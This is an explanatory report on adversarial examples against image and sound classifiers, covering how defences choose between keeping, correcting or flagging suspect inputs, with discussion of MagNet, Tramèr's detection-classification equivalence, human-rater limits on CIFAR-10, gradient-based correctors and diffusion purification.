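# Correcting or flagging adversarial examples: how a defence decides which attacked inputs to repair and which to send to human review

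## Adversarial examples and the three things a defence can do with them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a sentence or a web page, and a person often cannot see or hear the change. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004. In 2013, according to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks. Most work on defence since then has focused on training models that resist the changes. A smaller body of work deals with the suspicious inputs themselves. For each one, a defence can keep the model's answer, replace it with an estimate of the correct one, or withhold an automatic answer and pass the input to a person.

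### How a small change flips the answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by labelling an image as a 3 or a 7. It computes a score for every class, converts the scores into numbers that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest number. That number is the confidence score. It is not guaranteed to equal the probability that the answer is right, though people often read it that way. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest number. A small change can move an input close to the boundary across it.

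The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means 3, a negative total means 7, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A grey-toned scan of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, has a total of 2, which the logistic function converts to 88% confidence in a 3. An attacker then changes each pixel's brightness by 0.05, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.005, but across 784 pixels it falls by 3.92, to −1.92. The classifier now classifies the scan as a 7, with 87% confidence. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.14.

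Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument in general form. With *n* pixels, an average weight of size *m* and a change of ε per pixel, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested this attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel had moved by a quarter of the brightness range, which is plainly visible but does not stop a person reading the digit. Photographs contain far more pixels, and a much smaller change to each can be enough. In one demonstration, a change of about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file records altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier.

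It is doubtful that the same sum explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output varies close to an input and found that it is strongly non-linear, more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models but at best a rough guide to deep ones, though deep networks are undoubtedly vulnerable too.

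An adversarial change moves an input across the model's boundary without changing its true class. If the change had turned the 3 into something that people would read as a 7, the model would be right to change its answer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this precise for linear classifiers. Adversarial examples exist when the input lies nearer to the model's boundary than to the true boundary, or when the two boundaries run at very different angles. A small change can then cross the model's boundary without crossing the true one. Repair is conceivable because the input still belongs to its original class, but if the change is too large, nobody could recover that class.

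Networks can misclassify adversarial inputs with high confidence, so rejecting low-confidence answers would miss many of them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, one of the deeper networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Defences therefore add a detector, a separate part that scores how suspicious an input is.

### What the attacker may change and may know

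The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the defender assumes an attacker will make, under a stated measure of distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within distance ε of a natural input and that the model gets wrong. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. A clean input is one that nobody has tampered with, and the original label is the correct class of the input before the alteration.

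Robustness figures mean little without the attack budget. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked at a budget of 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The hardened model is thus about six points less accurate on clean images and still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked ones, which leaves many errors for a detector and a corrector to handle.

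An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the whole defence, including its detector and its corrector. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should always assume the attacker has this knowledge, as cryptographers do, because it is unrealistic to expect a system's design to stay secret. The defender may still keep secret something small and easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Carlini and colleagues give little weight to tests that use only existing attacks, because those attacks were tuned against other defences. The field's record supports them, as NIST describes a history of defences that were published after tests against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks.

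### Keep, correct or flag

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's classifier labels it a speed-limit sign, and a detector flags the image as adversarial. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses this case to show that detection alone does not determine what the car should do, because the safe response depends on the original label. If the car discards the image, it misses the instruction to stop and drives into the junction. If it stops at every suspected sign, it will also stop at a tampered speed-limit sign, where other drivers have no reason to expect it.

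Correction, also called repair or rectification, replaces the model's answer on a suspected input with an estimate of the correct label. Flagging, which many papers call rejection or abstention, withholds the automatic answer and passes the input to a person or a fallback. The third option is to keep the model's answer, which is what a defence usually does because most inputs to most systems are clean.

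Stopping without cause can be dangerous even without an attack. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 347 reports that may relate to needless automatic braking in one manufacturer's trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

The tampered stop sign is more a teaching example than a description of today's roads. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to make a stop sign or a 25 mph sign undetectable. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, though some worked every time against particular functions. One likely reason is that the cars store a sign's type and position once they detect it, and clear the record only after passing the sign. An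 attacker hiding a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once. If a defence wrongly corrected a speed-limit sign to a stop sign, the error would probably persist in the same way, so the storage that protects these cars from hidden signs could make the defence's mistakes worse.

Flagging suits systems in which a person can take over in time. A commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) sends the pages it is uncertain about to security analysts. NIST recounts that researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing an optimal change. Analysts therefore handled about 45 other uncertain pages for each adversarial one. That workload is manageable for web pages, which can wait in a queue.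 When a car is approaching a junction, there is no time for an analyst to review the input, so flagging has to trigger an automatic fallback or a handover to the driver.

### Four ways to be wrong

What each action leads to depends on whether the input was clean, which the defence does not know.

| Input | Keep the answer | Correct it | Flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right, if the model was right | Wrong correction, unless the corrector returns the original label | Needless flag |
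| Adversarial example | Miss | Original label, or a wrong correction | No automatic error, but a delay; needless if correction would have worked |

A miss is a successful adversarial example that the detector lets through, so the attacker's label stands. A false alarm is a clean input that the detector marks as suspicious. It does harm only when the defence then overwrites a correct answer or sends a person something that needed no attention. A wrong correction is an automatic correction that outputs any label other than the original one. On a clean input, it is arguably the worst of the four errors, because the defence has produced a mistake without an attacker. A needless flag wastes a reviewer's time and attention, either on a clean input or on an adversarial example that the corrector would have got right.

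How often a false alarm becomes a wrong correction depends on the corrector. Morimoto and colleagues built one that treats every input the detector flags as adversarial and alters it until the model's label changes. This makes sense for a real adversarial example, because its current label is wrong. But when the model has classified a clean image correctly, any new label is wrong, so nearly every false alarm would become a wrong correction. A gentler corrector might leave the labels of most clean inputs unchanged, and so could work with a detector that raises more false alarms.

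### MagNet and the two-part design

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence for image classifiers, made the pairing of a detector with a corrector well known. It started from the common conjecture that naturally occurring images for a given task fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel arrangements, called a manifold. Adversarial examples lie off this manifold, some far away and some close by.

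The right treatment seemed to depend on how far an image was from the region of natural images. An image far from the region may contain no digit at all, but a digit classifier must still output some class. Since there is no sensible label to restore, the defence should reject the image. An image just outside the region looks almost the same as nearby natural images, and the classifier fails on it only because training did not cover that spot. Moving it to the nearest natural image should therefore restore the right label. Large changes are also easy to detect and small ones easy to undo, so detection and repair seemed to cover each other's weaknesses.

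To measure the distance, MagNet used autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained only on clean images copies clean images well and strange ones badly, so MagNet used the size of the copying error as its suspicion score. Its detector rejected inputs with large errors, and its reformer replaced every remaining input with an autoencoder's copy and passed the copy to the classifier. Clean images also went through the reformer, so MagNet never kept the classifier's answer to an original input. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 99.1% on the easier handwritten digits.

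Against attackers who did not know the defence's parameters, MagNet handled more than 75% of adversarial examples correctly under each of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and at least 92% under each of ten on digits. Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as handled if the detector rejected it or if the classifier then gave the original label. That is a fair measure of security, but readers cannot tell from the combined figure how many inputs got their label back. In tests at different attack strengths, the reformer dealt with weak alterations and the detector with strong ones, as expected. Performance dipped in between, where alterations were too large to undo reliably but too small to detect reliably.

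The MagNet paper conceded that an attacker who knew the reformer's parameters could defeat it every time, and proposed picking one of several autoencoders at random so that attackers would not know which parameters were in use. Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that an attacker who knew about the defence but not its parameters could still defeat it. At least 99% of their attacks succeeded on both sets of images.

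### The order of operations

The broken defence left behind a workable division of tasks. A defence that uses all three actions adds two things that MagNet lacked, a way to leave an unsuspicious answer alone and a check on the repaired one. It runs in this order:

1. Score. The detector gives the input a number for how suspicious it is.
2. Decide. The defence compares the number with thresholds set in advance. It keeps the model's answer on inputs with low scores, and may flag some of the others at once if they look beyond repair. An adversarial example that passes as unsuspicious here never reaches the corrector, so no later step can undo a miss.
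3. Correct. The corrector proposes a label for each remaining input.
4. Check the correction. A corrector will usually output some label whether or not the input still contains enough to identify the right one. The defence needs separate grounds for accepting the proposal, for instance that several different repairs of the same input lead to the same label.
5. Flag. Inputs whose correction fails the check go to a person or a fallback, ideally with the model's first answer and the rejected correction attached, so that the reviewer can see what the dispute is about.

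## When the original label can still be recovered

A corrector can fail on an adversarial example for three reasons. First, the alteration may have removed everything in the picture that showed its original class. Second, some evidence may survive, but the input may have moved so far that originals from two different classes could have produced it, which leaves the label undetermined. Third, the input may still determine the label, but no known method can find it fast enough. A better algorithm helps only in the third case. In the other two, the input has to go to a person or a fallback, and in the first, the person may do no better than the machine.

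### What a repeated bit can survive

Error-correcting codes show exactly when a label can no longer be recovered. They add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. In the five-fold repetition code, the sender transmits the codeword 00000 for a 0 and the codeword 11111 for a 1. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. A code's minimum distance is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords, which is 5 for this code.

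A receiver who gets 00011 knows there was an error, because no sender transmits that string. The receiver can always pick the nearest codeword, or can correct nothing and report an error whenever the string is not a codeword. A mixed policy corrects a string that differs from a codeword in one position and reports an error if the nearest codeword is further away. The table shows what happens to a transmitted 0 under each policy, using the terms for a defence against adversarial examples.

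| Errors | Received | Always correct | Correct one error, flag the rest | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000 | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | 00001 | Right | Right | Flag |
| 2 | 00011 | Right | Flag | Flag |
| 3 | 00111 | Wrong correction | Flag | Flag |
| 4 | 01111 | Wrong correction | Wrong correction | Flag |
| 5 | 11111 | Miss | Miss | Miss |

The mixed policy is analogous to selective repair. It gives up correcting two errors so that three errors no longer produce a confident wrong answer. It still fails on four errors, because 01111 looks the same as a 1 with a single error.

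UC San Diego's lecture notes *Hamming Metric and the Minimum Distance* (2021) give the general rule that a code with minimum distance *d* can correct up to *t* errors while detecting up to *t* + *s* if and only if *d* ≥ 2*t* + *s* + 1. With *d* = 5, the receiver can correct 2 errors and detect no more than 2, correct 1 and detect 3, or correct none and detect 4. Each additional error the receiver corrects reduces the number it can detect by one. Image defences face a similar trade-off between correcting small changes and rejecting large ones.

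The string 00111 is also an example of an undetermined label. Two of the five copies still carry the original 0, so some evidence of it remains. But a 1 with two errors produces the same string, so a receiver who must allow for three errors cannot rule out either message. If errors were rare and random, 1 would be the better guess, but an attacker can choose the errors that make that guess wrong.

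The analogy with error-correcting codes is limited because engineers place codewords far apart on purpose, while the distance between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs is not designed. A decoder also has the complete list of codewords, while an image defence has to learn from examples what natural images look like. If the perturbation budget is large compared with the distance between classes, the attacked image does not determine the original label. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found this problem in the evaluation of a detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), where the budget for handwritten digits exceeded the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With such a budget, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, and no defence could then detect or undo the change.

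### Flagging at one distance, correcting at half of it

The repetition code can detect four errors or correct two. Tramèr proved that the same factor of two applies to adversarial examples. The proof uses "detector" to mean a classifier that can also decline to answer, so "flagging classifier" is a clearer name. Such a classifier is robust at distance ε on a clean input if it labels that input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the original label or flags the input. Requiring a correct label on the clean input rules out the trivial defence of flagging everything.

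Given a flagging classifier of this kind, one can build an ordinary classifier, which never flags, that withstands changes of up to ε/2. It treats an altered input as follows:

1. Run the flagging classifier. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it flags the input, search every point within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the flagging classifier does not flag.
3. Output the label of whichever point the search finds. If there is none, output a label at random.

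Suppose the attacker has moved a clean input by at most ε/2. Within ε of the clean input, the flagging classifier either gives the original label or flags. The altered input lies within that distance, so if step 1 returns a label, it is the original one. Otherwise, the search looks within ε/2 of the altered input for a point that the classifier labels. It always finds one, because the clean input is such a point. It may find a different point, but that point is at most ε/2 from the altered input, which is at most ε/2 from the clean one. By the triangle inequality, the point found is at most ε from the clean input, so its label is also the original one.

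Real classifiers are robust on only some inputs, but the argument applies to each input separately. The new classifier's failure rate at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the flagging classifier's at ε, and its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high.

The converse turns an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a flagging classifier for ε. The flagging classifier runs the original one, then searches within ε/2 of the input for any point with a different label. If it finds one, it flags the input, and otherwise it outputs the label. Suppose it output a wrong label for an input at distance ε from a clean one. Then every point within ε/2 of that input would have the same wrong label, including the point halfway to the clean input. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of the clean input, where the original classifier is right by assumption. Tramèr states this result for any distance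 measure, though this argument needs a halfway point to exist, as it does for the usual image distances.

A defence built in this direction performs much worse on clean inputs, because it flags every one that lies close to the classifier's boundary. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked at 8/255. The construction would turn it into a flagging classifier for 16/255, twice the budget, but would also flag about one in five of the clean images that the model now classifies correctly.

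### A correction that nobody can compute

The search in step 2 is in principle a perfect repair procedure, but it is infeasible in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If the search can change each value by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9 choices per value and roughly 10 to the power of 2,931 candidate images. A method that improves the image step by step would avoid listing them all, but for a deep network it can get stuck before it reaches an image that the network accepts. Tramèr therefore offers the construction as a tool for reasoning about what a claim about detection implies.

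The label here can be recovered in principle, but doing so takes too much computation in practice. It is not known whether a faster method exists, and the answer may depend on the task. Researchers have built artificial classification tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr points out that the theorem does not imply that flagging is also hard on these tasks, because a good flagging classifier would yield only a slow robust classifier, which the hardness results do not rule out. A defence might therefore be able to flag attacked inputs quickly on such a task even though it could not correct them quickly. Natural photographs are probably different, because people recognise slightly altered pictures easily, so some efficient process for doing so must exist.

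The factor of two also appears among defences that run at a practical speed. Tramèr compared two certified defences for CIFAR-10, meaning that their robustness is proved against every attack within the budget. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues kept the right label on 39% of images at 4/255, while a flagging classifier by Sheikholeslami and colleagues was robust on 37% at 8/255. With the budgets doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. For these methods, the option to flag allowed the defence to withstand about twice the budget at a similar success rate, as the theorem would suggest.

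### What the theorem implied about published detectors

One hypothetical defence for CIFAR-10 always answers and claims 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Another may flag inputs instead, and claims 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time. When Tramèr wrote, however, specialists would have doubted the first claim more. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, and most people thought detection was easier than classification.

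Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the error rate on clean images, then subtracted the total from 100%. The result is a lower bound on the claimed robustness, because the sum may count one image twice. For Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves at least 56%. The theorem then implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at half the budget, compared with 10% for the best known classifier. Miller and colleagues' detector (2019) implied 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

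Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. For three of the twelve, the excess was below ten percentage points, and one of those implied 7%, against 5% for the best existing classifier. For the other nine it was at least eleven points, yet none of the papers had announced a breakthrough in robust classification. The most likely explanation is that most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors completely. The claims made for the two detectors that passed were more modest, but passing doesn't show that those claims were right.

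The argument would be weaker if a classifier as slow as the implied one could be that robust, and perhaps it could. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but gives two reasons for doubt. Standard adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fails on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data more than of computing. Also, nobody had found a way to gain robustness by spending more time on each input. The comparison seems sound as a check on implausible claims, though it cannot prove any particular claim false.

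This result implies that a detector that catches every attack within ε already contains the information needed to repair every attack within ε/2. Detection is therefore harder than it looks, and progress on either detection or repair should bring progress on the other. A detector that seems far ahead of all known correctors has probably not been tested against a strong attack.

The theorem applies only to alterations measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes patches, which are blocks of pixels that the attacker may overwrite, when they are measured by size. Two small patches in opposite corners of a picture add up to a change that only one very large patch could cover. Patches that hide the object also remove the evidence for the original label.

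### Images that people cannot read either

The discussion so far assumes that an image altered within the budget still belongs to its original class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this with human raters in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They had trained the classifier that now leads the CIFAR-10 ranking and run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the 10,000 test images at a budget of 8/255. The model classified 7,371 images correctly and 2,629 incorrectly. About 630 of those errors occur even without an attack, since the model's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%.

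Three people then classified all 2,629 attacked images with no time limit, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. Afterwards they did the same for the clean versions, which provide a baseline because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and some are hard to recognise even untouched. The raters' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and at least 21% lower for each rater.

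Bartoldson and colleagues used this to estimate a ceiling. If the raters would have recognised all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The raters never saw those images, so the true figure could be somewhat lower. Separately, the team had fitted curves to the results of more than 200 training runs, and the curves levelled off near 90% robust accuracy, however large the model or its training set. Both estimates are rough and come from one laboratory, so the ceiling remains uncertain, but they rely on quite different evidence.

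The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4, an AI model that can read images) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest of the invalid images showed nothing the raters could clearly identify.

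A human reviewer who sees a blurred shape will at least know that the case is doubtful, but one who sees a convincing dog will confirm the wrong label, and the defence will then record the attack as a false alarm. The reviewer sees no sign of an error, just as the repetition code shows none when an attacker flips all five copies.

The 90% is best treated as provisional because it comes from only three raters, all members of the research team. They knew the dataset and knew that the images had been attacked. They also always saw the attacked version of an image before the clean one, so some may have remembered it the second time, which would exaggerate the drop. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the images into a public quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

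The finding may also be particular to robust models. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that altered images fool people more readily if the attacker made them against a network trained to resist attacks. That makes sense, because faint noise doesn't fool such a network, so the attacker has to change visible features. An ordinary classifier fails under much subtler changes, which presumably leave the object recognisable far more often. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect in another robust defence, where successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well, though it gives no count.

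The raters' answers show only what people can see. A picture that no person can read might still hold traces of its class that a machine could use, just as 00111 still holds two zeros. GPT-4 did not find many such traces that people had missed, as it recognised only 44% of the attacked images, against about 64% for the average rater. In practice it is hard to tell whether the evidence for a label has been lost or the label is undetermined, and in either case a defence can do little except decline to answer.

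### How far the best models are from that ceiling

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack within the budget has produced. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' model leads with 73.71%. The 75.28% that Bunzel reports is the accuracy of a modified version of that model under AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack reduced the modified version's accuracy to 73.10%, below the original's.

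The top of the ranking has hardly changed. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 model first, and Bunzel's survey the following month found no CIFAR-10 entry at this budget from after 2024. This may partly reflect a lack of submissions. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack with a different type of network, but the ranking does not include this model. It is unclear how the model would fare against an attack designed specifically for it.

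The best models are therefore about 15 to 17 points below the estimated human ceiling. For the leading model, this gap consists of about 1,675 attacked images that it gets wrong but the average rater still recognises, or nearly two thirds of its errors. So most of the remaining errors can still be corrected, at least by a person, using evidence in the image that current models fail to use.

Larger versions of the same models will not match human performance soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that doing so with their training method would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited training images. That would keep 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use busy for about 3,000 years. A corrector, which runs after training, is one way to try to recover the labels of those images with less computation. Even a corrector that matched the average rater would leave about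 950 of the 2,629 images without their original label, and for many of those it would need to detect that it had no reliable label to offer.

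## Correcting images and sound

Most correctors for images and sound work in one of two ways. Some push the suspected input until the model changes its label, on the theory that the input lies just past the boundary of its original class. This works almost perfectly against attacks that stop close to the boundary. Others clean the input with a generative model, which has learned what natural images or recordings are like, and then classify the result. Cleaning makes no assumption about where an attack stops. Researchers have tested it against attackers who knew about it, and its success usually fell a great deal.

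### Pushing the input back over the boundary

Many attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label, so the altered input ends up only just on the wrong side. Morimoto and colleagues exploit this by attacking the input a second time. Their corrector, which treats every input it receives as adversarial, works in four steps:

1. Take the suspected input *x* and the model's current label for it, *y*.
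2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss for that label. The loss measures how poorly the model's output fits *y*, and the gradient shows in which direction to change each pixel to raise it. Raising the loss lowers the model's confidence in *y*.
3. Move every pixel by a tiny amount *s* in that direction, and increase *s* until the label changes.
4. Output the new label.

The pushed input is *x* + *s* × sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*)), where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel. This simplest version computes the gradient once. A second recomputes it after every step, and a third estimates the distance to each neighbouring class and moves the input towards the nearest one.

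The linear classifier from the start of this report shows why this can work. The attacker moved each pixel in an image of a 3 by 0.05, which left the total at −1.92. Moving each pixel back by 0.0245 brings the total above zero and returns the label to 3, although this undoes only about half of the attacker's change.

For deep networks, the argument needs stronger assumptions. Suppose the attacker has added the smallest change δ that flips the label of an original input *x*₀. Then removing any small fraction μ of the change restores the label, because *x*₀ + (1 − μ)δ is back on the original side of the boundary. The corrector has neither *x*₀ nor δ, so it must infer the direction of −δ from the attacked input alone. The gradient gives that direction if the input lies very close to the boundary of its original class, the model is roughly linear there, and every class other than the current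 and original ones has a negligible score. The last condition leaves only two classes, so an input that leaves the wrong class enters the right one. When a third class is nearby, the correction may move the input into that class instead.

Tramèr's theoretical repair procedure also searches near the attacked input for a different answer, but it accepts only a point that a robust flagging classifier labels instead of flagging. The second attack accepts the first label that differs from the current one, which makes it fast enough to use but provides no evidence that the new label is right.

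### How often the original label came back

Morimoto and colleagues tested the corrector on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They used seven attacks, five that follow the classifier's gradients and two that only query it. For each combination of dataset and attack, they collected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Correction accuracy on these images ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and the choice of corrector version made little difference.

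The corrector's pushes were tiny. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack, one of the strongest, changed images by an average of 0.157, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The corrector's second version needed a push of 0.0005 to flip the label back. The method therefore recovers the label without restoring the original image, and a reviewer who opened the "corrected" image would see almost the same pixels as before.

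The push did not have to reverse the attack to restore the right label. The LocalSearch attack alters a few pixels at a time and uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, the corrector's pushes were almost at right angles to the attack's changes, yet they restored 91% of the labels. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such images sit where the region of the wrong class bulges into that of the original class, so pushes in many directions lead back to the right label.

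A second experiment supports this explanation for most attacks, though less so for LocalSearch. The team adapted a defence for text, adding random noise to 25 copies of each image and taking the majority label. If the boundary were flat, the noise should move a copy across it at most half the time. On ImageNet, the vote recovered up to 98.8% of the labels after one gradient attack, so most of the surrounding points must have belonged to the original class. After LocalSearch, it recovered at most 42% on any dataset. The noise level also needed careful tuning. For the same gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the vote recovered 14% of the labels with very weak noise, 80% with moderate noise and 15% with strong noise. The second attack doesn't need this tuning because it continues until the label changes.

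Earlier image correctors did worse. Kao and colleagues (2022) located the regions that most influenced the classifier's answer, then altered or removed them. They also tried several generic ways of cleaning an image, including the autoencoder from MagNet. The table shows the lowest and highest correction accuracy across four attacks.

| Corrector | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Second attack, simplest version | 99.6–100% | 99.0–100% |
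| Altering influential regions | 88.9–97.2% | 58.1–93.6% |
| MagNet's autoencoder | 50.0–76.0% | 44.6–73.1% |
| Blurring the whole image | 38.9–61.6% | 27.1–32.2% |
| Blacking out random pixels | 26.0–32.0% | 12.0–25.0% |
| JPEG compression | 0–11.1% | 0–40.4% |

Morimoto and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from Kao's paper, so the methods were not compared on identical images and trained classifiers. That could explain a difference of a few points, but it could hardly explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

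The method also worked on sound. The team applied it to a network that recognises ten spoken commands, using 100 recordings of each command and the same settings as for images. It recovered at least 97.9% of the labels after each of five gradient attacks. Being able to keep the same settings is an advantage over blurring or compression, which a designer has to adapt to each kind of input.

### Attacks that land deeper or in an unlikely class

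In the tests so far, the attacker accepted any wrong label. An attacker who wants a particular label often has to move the input further, and may move it into a class that does not border the original one. Morimoto and colleagues tested this by aiming attacks at the classes the model ranked second to fifth for the original image. The table shows the correction accuracy of the simplest version.

| Attack | Aimed at 2nd class | 3rd | 5th |
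|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| Selected pixels, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 93.9% | 86.3% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 72.8% | 60.2% | 51.7% |
| Single gradient step, CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 27.0% | 12.2% |

The single-step attack is the crudest of these but the hardest to correct. It moves in a straight line towards the chosen class without searching for the smallest change that would work. Its average change on CIFAR-10 grew from 1.1 for the second class to 9.2 for the fifth, while Carlini and Wagner's grew only from 0.16 to 0.27. Picking at random among the nine remaining labels would be right 11% of the time, so a correction rate of 12.2% is hardly better than guessing.

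The team plotted some of the failures and found two patterns. In one, a third class lay between the wrong class and the original one, and the push stopped there. In the other, the original class was close by, but the gradient pointed elsewhere. The first pattern violates the method's assumption that only two classes are involved, and the second violates its assumption that the boundary is flat.

Whether the corrector recovers the right label depends on how far the attacked image has gone past the classifier's decision boundary and which classes meet there, not on its distance from the original image in itself. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's labels, and its untargeted attacks on ImageNet changed images by an average distance of 23, far more than any other attack in that test. The corrector still recovered at least 99.7% of the labels, because HopSkipJump finishes by moving along the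 boundary, which leaves the altered image right next to it.

All these attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the high rates apply only to attackers who do not know about the corrector. An informed attacker would have no reason to stop at the boundary if the perturbation budget allowed a larger change. The results for targeted attacks show how far correction accuracy can fall even when the attacker is not trying to defeat the corrector.

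### Adding a detector

Morimoto and colleagues also combined the corrector with an existing detector, Attack as Defense (Zhao and colleagues, 2021). This detector attacks each input and measures how much effort it takes to change the label. Adversarial examples usually take less effort than clean inputs, so the detector and the corrector rely on the same property.

On ImageNet, one version of the detector caught 99.3% of the adversarial examples, averaged over four attacks, and 98.2% got their original label back. On CIFAR-10, a sensitive version caught 95.3%, and 90.4% got their label back, with misses and failed corrections about equally common. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean images, whose labels the corrector then overwrote. A more cautious version caught only 77.5%, and 74.5% got their label back, so most of its errors were misses.

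On CIFAR-10, the corrector performed below its average against the single-step attack. It restored only about 80% of the labels on images that the sensitive detector had caught, compared with 99% in the first experiment. This test used different classifiers, so the near-perfect rates may not carry over from one model to another.

### Cleaning the input with a generative model

Cleaning, which researchers call adversarial purification, does not depend on where the attack stopped. Most current methods use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern:

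1. Mix the input with random noise. The result is √*a* × input + √(1 − *a*) × noise, where *a* starts at 1 and falls as the number of noising steps increases.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise gradually. The model has learned from clean images, so it tends to produce something that looks like one.
3. Classify the cleaned image and output its label.

The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern. As the noise increases, altered and clean inputs become harder to tell apart, until a good enough diffusion model has no trace of the attack to reproduce. But noise also makes classes such as cats and dogs harder to tell apart. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, point out that the mathematical guarantee behind DiffPure covers only the first effect. The cleaned image should look natural, but it may belong to a different class. They call this purification error.

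They illustrate this with data that cluster around two values, +1 and −1. In the simplest version, the denoiser returns each noisy value to the closer of the two. A value that starts at +1 ends up at −1 in about 2% of runs when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% when it is 1, and 31% when it is 2. Even without an attack, the noise has erased the evidence of where the value started, much as a large attack can.

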